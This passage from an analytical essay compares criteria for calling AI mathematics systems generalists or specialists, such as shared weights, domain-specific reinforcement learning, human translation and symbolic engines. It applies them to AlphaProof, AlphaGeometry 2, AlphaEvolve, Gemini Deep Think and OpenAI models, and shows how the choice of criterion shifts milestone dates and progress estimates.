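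Anthropic's unreleased models have a similar record. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two assumptions about how slow certain computations must be, one for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. At the end of November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

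Two days later the company posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question in functional analysis about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces must always map some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

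This range rules out the narrowest explanations. AlphaGeometry had a symbolic engine with rules for plane geometry, but nobody has one with rules for both number theory and network algorithms. The results also don't look like the output of an evaluator-driven search such as AlphaEvolve, which is best at constructing particular objects, because Leech and colleagues count counterexamples in only 21% of OpenAI's 372 problems, and most of the others are proofs of general statements. Training in one branch of mathematics is also an unlikely explanation, given how unevenly AlphaProof did across branches.

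Reinforcement learning on proofs from every branch of mathematics would explain the results quite well. The subjects differ, but the task is nearly always to prove or disprove a precisely stated claim, so the results are little evidence of how the model would handle work that starts with a confused client. The lattice results affect which codes governments and companies should adopt, but a panel of cryptographers, not the model, worked out what they mean for current standards.

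Three results from Anthropic's internal models are evidence about a single model only if the same weights produced all three. If Anthropic used successive versions, or gave one of them extra training in cryptography, the results show breadth in its research programme, which is still useful for forecasting what the company can do next. The same caution applies to OpenAI, which was still training its model when the Navier–Stokes run began.

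### Outside tests in order of strength

**A laboratory's word** is the weakest evidence, but it has some value. Researchers who make specific public claims risk their reputations if a colleague or a later paper contradicts them, and OpenAI's account of First Proof includes several facts that make its result look worse. A statement is stronger evidence when it names something the laboratory did not do, as OpenAI's did in May, than when it only calls a technique general. A laboratory's word is often the only evidence about the conditions of an unsupervised contest run and the amount of domain-specific RL.

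**Many different tasks by one named model** are better evidence, and bear directly on the shared-weights criterion. GPT-6 Astra is the best example among OpenAI's mathematical models. The company credited the ten solutions of August 2026 to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", and later released GPT-6 Astra. Besides its FrontierMath result, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer) and 100% on ExploitBench (a test of hacking). Most people would consider these different tasks. However, the internal version may have had somewhat different weights, and OpenAI chose which tests to report.

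**Public release** removes the second doubt, because outsiders can then choose the tasks. They can give the model a dull legal question that its developer never thought of testing, or state a problem in plain words to see whether the model needs a translation. Rerunning the original milestone is less informative, because if the model was trained after the solution was published, its training data may include that solution. Outsiders who use the model through a company's website can't see whether other software helps produce the answer, but they can if they download the weights, because they then control every program that runs around them.

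Releasing a model helps outsiders check a result only if that model produced the result. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October manuscripts. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for the hardest projects. Unless OpenAI says the two are the same, tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence only about a related model.

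Even downloadable weights do not reveal whether a developer trained a broad model separately in each field. Only a published description of the training can show this, and therefore whether the system passes the criterion about domain-specific RL. For example, Guo and colleagues' table of prompts for DeepSeek-R1 shows that the model fails the strict version of that criterion.

Even when a laboratory publishes its training recipe, readers must take part of it on trust. The recipe is much stronger evidence if the developer also releases the data and code, because others can then repeat the training, or leave the mathematics out and see what changes. This is feasible for a model the size of QED-Nano, but for a frontier model it would cost far more than most universities could pay.

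| Evidence | Shared weights | No domain-specific RL | No human translation | No symbolic engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's word | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |
| Many unlike tasks by one named model | Mostly settles it | No | Sometimes, if the tests use ordinary requests | No |
| Public release | Settles it for the released model | No | Settles what the model can accept | Only if the weights can be downloaded |
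| Published training | Helps, but someone must still test the model | Settles it, if complete and accurate | No | Reveals engines used in training |

The table ranks each kind of evidence for a typical case, and a laboratory can supply more than one. DeepSeek published R1's weights as well as its training, so outsiders can say more about R1 than about far more capable models. For the famous results of late 2026, outsiders can usually check the theorem in great detail but can check almost nothing about the model that produced it.

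## How does each criterion sort the same systems?

We apply the four criteria to six well-known systems in the table, where "yes" means the system counts as a generalist by that criterion. Four of the 24 answers are missing because OpenAI has not published them. The entries describe each system as it ran for its milestone and exclude tools that its developers tested only in side experiments.

| System | Shared weights | No domain-specific RL | No human translation | No symbolic engine |
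|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | No: the prover only proves Lean statements | No: about 80,000 TPU-days of it | No: experts wrote the Lean statements | Yes: Lean's tactics fill only small gaps |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | No: its models only work on geometry | Yes: its models learned by predicting text | No: people put the problems into its language | No: the engine makes the deductions |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes: ordinary Gemini models write the code | Partly: none on its target problems, but probably some in Gemini's own training | No: a user supplies the evaluator | Yes: the search has no rules about any subject |
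| Gemini Deep Think at IMO 2025 | Yes: it is a version of Gemini | No: extra RL with theorem-proving data | Yes: it read the official texts | Yes: Google reports none |
| OpenAI's IMO 2025 model | Undisclosed: OpenAI calls it general but did not release it | Undisclosed: some is very likely | Yes: it read the official texts | Yes: it used no tools, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's internal model of late 2026 | Undisclosed: OpenAI does not name its other tests | Undisclosed: some is very likely | Yes: Lean came afterwards | Yes: OpenAI reports none, though agents could run code |

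AlphaProof is a specialist by every criterion except the one about engines. Hubert and colleagues did add about 100 elementary theorems to Lean's library, along with tactics for routine jobs such as simplifying numerals. But many of these are now in the public library because they are useful to other Lean users, so they hardly amount to an engine for Olympiad problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 counts as a generalist only under the RL criterion, and only on a technicality, because its models learned by imitation but solely from geometry theorems. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest RL as one way to solve the problems the system still can't, so an improved version might fail this criterion too. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, classes AlphaGeometry and its successor as "problem-specific formal reasoning", which matches the results under the other three criteria. *Newclid* (2024) adds that the original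 AlphaGeometry "overfits" on Olympiad problems compared with plane geometry in general, so its real domain was narrower than geometry.

AlphaEvolve meets two of the criteria, partly meets another and fails one. Gemini Deep Think meets all of them except the strict ban on domain-specific RL. OpenAI's two models probably get the same results as Gemini Deep Think, but the only evidence on shared weights is the company's own statement.

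### The criteria that disagree most

For each pair of criteria, we can count how often they give opposite answers, leaving out systems with "partly" or "undisclosed" for either one.

| Pair of criteria | Opposite answers |
|---|---|
| Domain-specific RL and symbolic engine | 3 of 3 systems |
| Domain-specific RL and shared weights | 2 of 3 |
| Domain-specific RL and human translation | 2 of 3 |
| Human translation and symbolic engine | 2 of 6 |
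| Shared weights and human translation | 1 of 4 |
| Shared weights and symbolic engine | 1 of 4 |

These numbers are small, but the first row makes sense because hand-written rules and RL are two ways to make a system good at one subject, and a developer who uses one has less need of the other. AlphaGeometry 2's engine produced theorems with proofs attached, so its models could learn by imitation. AlphaProof had no such engine and had to find most of its proofs by trial and error. A reader who checks only for engines will therefore miss specialists trained with RL, and a reader who checks only for RL will miss AlphaGeometry 2. InternGeometry used both methods, so it fails both criteria.

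The domain-specific RL and shared-weights criteria classify some systems differently because a model can have heavy RL training in one subject and still be broad, like Deep Think, or have no RL training and still be narrow, like AlphaGeometry 2's models.

If the criterion also covered imitation, AlphaGeometry 2 would fail, and no system in the table would clearly pass. So a yes-or-no version is either easy to satisfy by accident or nearly impossible to satisfy. Recording how much practice each system had, and what kind, would be more useful.

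### When did AI reach medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The criterion also changes the date of a milestone. If only the score matters, AI reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 points, one short of gold. But AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants have an average of an hour and a half. If the system must also meet the contest's time limit, the date moves to July 2025, when Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model each scored 35 points.

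| Condition | First medal-level result |
|---|---|
| Score only | July 2024, silver |
| Contest time | July 2025, gold |
| Shared weights | July 2025, gold |
| No human translation | July 2025, gold |
| No symbolic engine | July 2024, bronze |
| No domain-specific RL | Not yet shown |

The medal is bronze because the criterion rules out AlphaGeometry 2's engine, leaving only AlphaProof's 21 points, and bronze began at 16 that year. The date for human translation is also less firm, because a machine correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved in a side experiment by Google DeepMind. A reader who asks only whether the system could have done without people might therefore also choose July 2024, again with bronze.

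The strict RL criterion gives no date, because AlphaProof and Deep Think both fail it and OpenAI has not said enough about its model to judge it. It would be odd to conclude from this that AI has still not reached medal level, which is one reason not to use the criterion for dating.

Journalists have used both dates. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* treats the two Google results as one series, rising from 28 points to 35 "in just 12 months". TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* makes the same comparison but mentions that the earlier system needed translated problems. Scientific American wrote in 2025 that AI had failed spectacularly at such problems "until just this year", which is roughly right if only general models count but wrong if AlphaProof is included.

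#### The effect on estimates of progress

Combining the two results in a single series shows an improvement of seven points in a year, or a sixth of the maximum score. This difference does not measure the progress of either specialist or generalist systems, because a pair of specialists achieved the first result and a general model achieved the second.

General models improved much faster than that. In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini had solved none of their 50 Olympiad geometry problems. Five months later, general models from both companies solved that year's geometry problem and four others. Even people at OpenAI had not expected this. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Noam Brown recalled that a colleague had put the chance of gold below one in three about two months before the contest. The colleague evidently did not see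 the specialists' near miss the previous summer as strong evidence of how a general model would do.

The starting date matters even more when someone extrapolates to harder work. In the same interview, Alexander Wei estimated that an Olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about 1.5 hours, and that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's general-purpose models disproved the conjecture about unit distances. If we count that as a 1,500-hour problem, the length of task that AI could manage had doubled

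$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}500}{1.5} \approx 10$$

times since it reached medal level. Counting from July 2024, this took 22 months, or 2.2 months per doubling. Counting from July 2025, it took 10 months, or one month per doubling.

Neither figure is a good estimate of AI's time horizon. Wei's 1,500 hours is a round number for a year's work, and one success does not show that a model succeeds half the time, which METR's measure requires. But the choice of date alone changes the estimated pace by a factor of more than two, and would do so even with better data.

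July 2025 is the better starting date for a forecast about general models, because the systems at both ends are then of the same kind. July 2024 is better for finding when RL and search could first produce Olympiad proofs at any cost. Comparing systems of the same kind does not guarantee a good forecast. Wei still thought the Millennium Prize problems were "very far away" just after seeing a general model win gold, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes 14 months after the contest.

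### Three ways to combine the criteria

A reader who wants one label could require a system to pass all four criteria or only a majority. The reader could also skip the single label and report a profile that lists the result for each criterion.

AlphaEvolve is a good test case because the criteria class it differently. The other good test case is SU-01, the reasoning model that reached gold level after RL on mathematics and physics problems. It reads ordinary text and has no symbolic engine. It is rated "partly" on shared weights because its developers showed that it is good at several sciences but did not test it on writing or office work. For the majority rule, "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point.

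| Rule | AlphaEvolve | SU-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Require all four | Specialist | Specialist |
| Require a majority | Generalist, with 2.5 of 4 | Generalist, with 2.5 of 4 |
| Report a profile | Broad weights; no RL on its target problems; needs a human-supplied evaluator; no engine | Weights broad within science; heavy RL on mathematics and physics; reads ordinary text; no engine |

If a system must meet all four criteria to count as a generalist, both systems are specialists, as are AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2, Gemini Deep Think and probably OpenAI's models. This rule is of little help to someone who wants to know whether Gemini or AlphaProof could draft a contract, because it puts them in the same class. Its only advantage is that meeting all four would be strong evidence that a future system is a generalist.

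The majority rule gives AlphaEvolve and SU-01 the same score for nearly opposite reasons. AlphaEvolve uses models that cover almost every subject, but it can work only on problems whose solutions a program can score. SU-01 accepts any question, but its developers concentrated its training on a few subjects. Both labels also depend on how we count "partly", because if it earned no points, each system would get two points out of four, which is a tie.

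A deeper fault is that the rule weights every criterion equally. A language model can now easily read plain English and work without an engine, however narrow its training. QED-Nano, a small proof-writing model that its developers call domain-specific, would get two of the four points for those abilities. We could give some criteria more weight, but the right weights depend on what the reader wants to know, and the reader can't see that choice in a single score.

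The profile distinguishes AlphaEvolve from SU-01. It can also leave an answer as "undisclosed", whereas under the majority rule OpenAI's two models could score anything from two to four. But four answers don't fit in a headline, and a law such as the AI Act must either cover a model or not. Someone who needs a one-word label can still use one if they name the criterion. "A generalist, in that the same weights also write code and letters" is short enough for a news story, and a reader can check it.

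### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

#### Will the skill appear in other fields?

Domain-specific RL matters most here, because a skill that came from practice in mathematics will probably need similar practice in law or medicine.

A sceptic could reply that the criterion is a poor predictor. Deep Think was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, but Lin and Cheng reported that a version of it reached gold level in programming two months later. If a developer can repeat the training in other fields, its use in mathematics is no reason to expect the system's skill to stay limited to mathematics.

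This is a good reply to anyone who thinks domain-specific RL confines a skill to one field. But the need for more training still affects when the skill will appear in other fields, and in which of them first. When Sequoia's interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei did not say that it does, but said his team had developed general RL techniques and was excited to use them in other domains. Brown added that building the result into OpenAI's other models would take time. Both were describing further work, which will go faster in fields with plenty of tasks and a reliable way to mark the answers.

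#### How much can the system do on its own?

Human translation is the most relevant criterion for autonomy, since a system that needs an expert to restate each problem cannot work through a list of them on its own. AlphaGeometry 2 also needs a diagram, which a person generally had to draw for problems whose points cannot be constructed one at a time. Chervonyi and colleagues have partly automated both steps. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 Olympiad problems that the system's language can express, and a separate program found diagrams for 43 of the 44 within an hour.

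The Navier–Stokes run does not fit this match neatly. It needed no translation, but OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents between tasks and passed ideas from one group to another. AlphaProof fails the criterion because it needed experts at the start. Its search and training then ran automatically for days, so in that respect it was the more autonomous of the two.

So a pass shows only that a system can do without one kind of help. Failing is still a firmer limit than needing steering, because AlphaProof cannot begin without a formal statement, whereas OpenAI's model can often work without guidance. Dent reported that most results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Judging autonomy also requires knowing who chose the problem, who intervened during the run and who selected the final answer.

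#### How much credit does learning deserve?

Symbolic engines are the first thing to check, because their rules come from people. Newclid concentrated on AlphaGeometry's engine rather than its language model, judging that the engine contributed more to the final score. AlphaGeometry 2's results support this. Its engine alone solves 16 of the 50 Olympiad problems, and one language model raised that to 27 after only 250 training steps. So little training could add 11 problems because the engine still did the deductions.

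But search, as well as learning, accounts for some of the success that isn't due to the engine. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2's models on 26 problems that require extra points. The system solved two when the models gave only their single most likely suggestion, and nine when they gave 32 varied suggestions, without further training. A system without an engine could owe even more of its success to making a huge number of attempts.

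The engine criterion is therefore an incomplete measure of credit, but it identifies the part that people would have to rewrite for another field. A search procedure can often be used in a new field unchanged. To separate search from learning, developers can keep the search fixed and change the model. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce such a comparison for AlphaEvolve and its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models, so learning probably deserves more of the credit for its results. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

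#### Does one deployed model have the skill?

A company deciding whether to buy access to a model needs to know whether the same product can do both difficult mathematics and the company's other work. The shared-weights criterion is the most direct test of this. For example, OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a single model that nearly saturates the hardest tier of FrontierMath and can also fill in an American tax form or format a legal document.

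The model that reaches a milestone is often not the one on sale. Willison described Google's entry at the 2025 Olympiad as a "custom research model". He also recorded that Wei, when announcing OpenAI's result, said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A laboratory could win medals with a very broad model and sell a weaker one.

For this purpose, the criterion has to apply to the released model, and someone has to test that model on the milestone's kind of task. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports such a test, commissioned by Google, of the public version of Deep Think. It found that the model had improved at precise computation and at using background knowledge, and could be a helpful research assistant. It also found limited creativity and occasional trouble with citations, which a buyer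 could not have learned from the gold medal.
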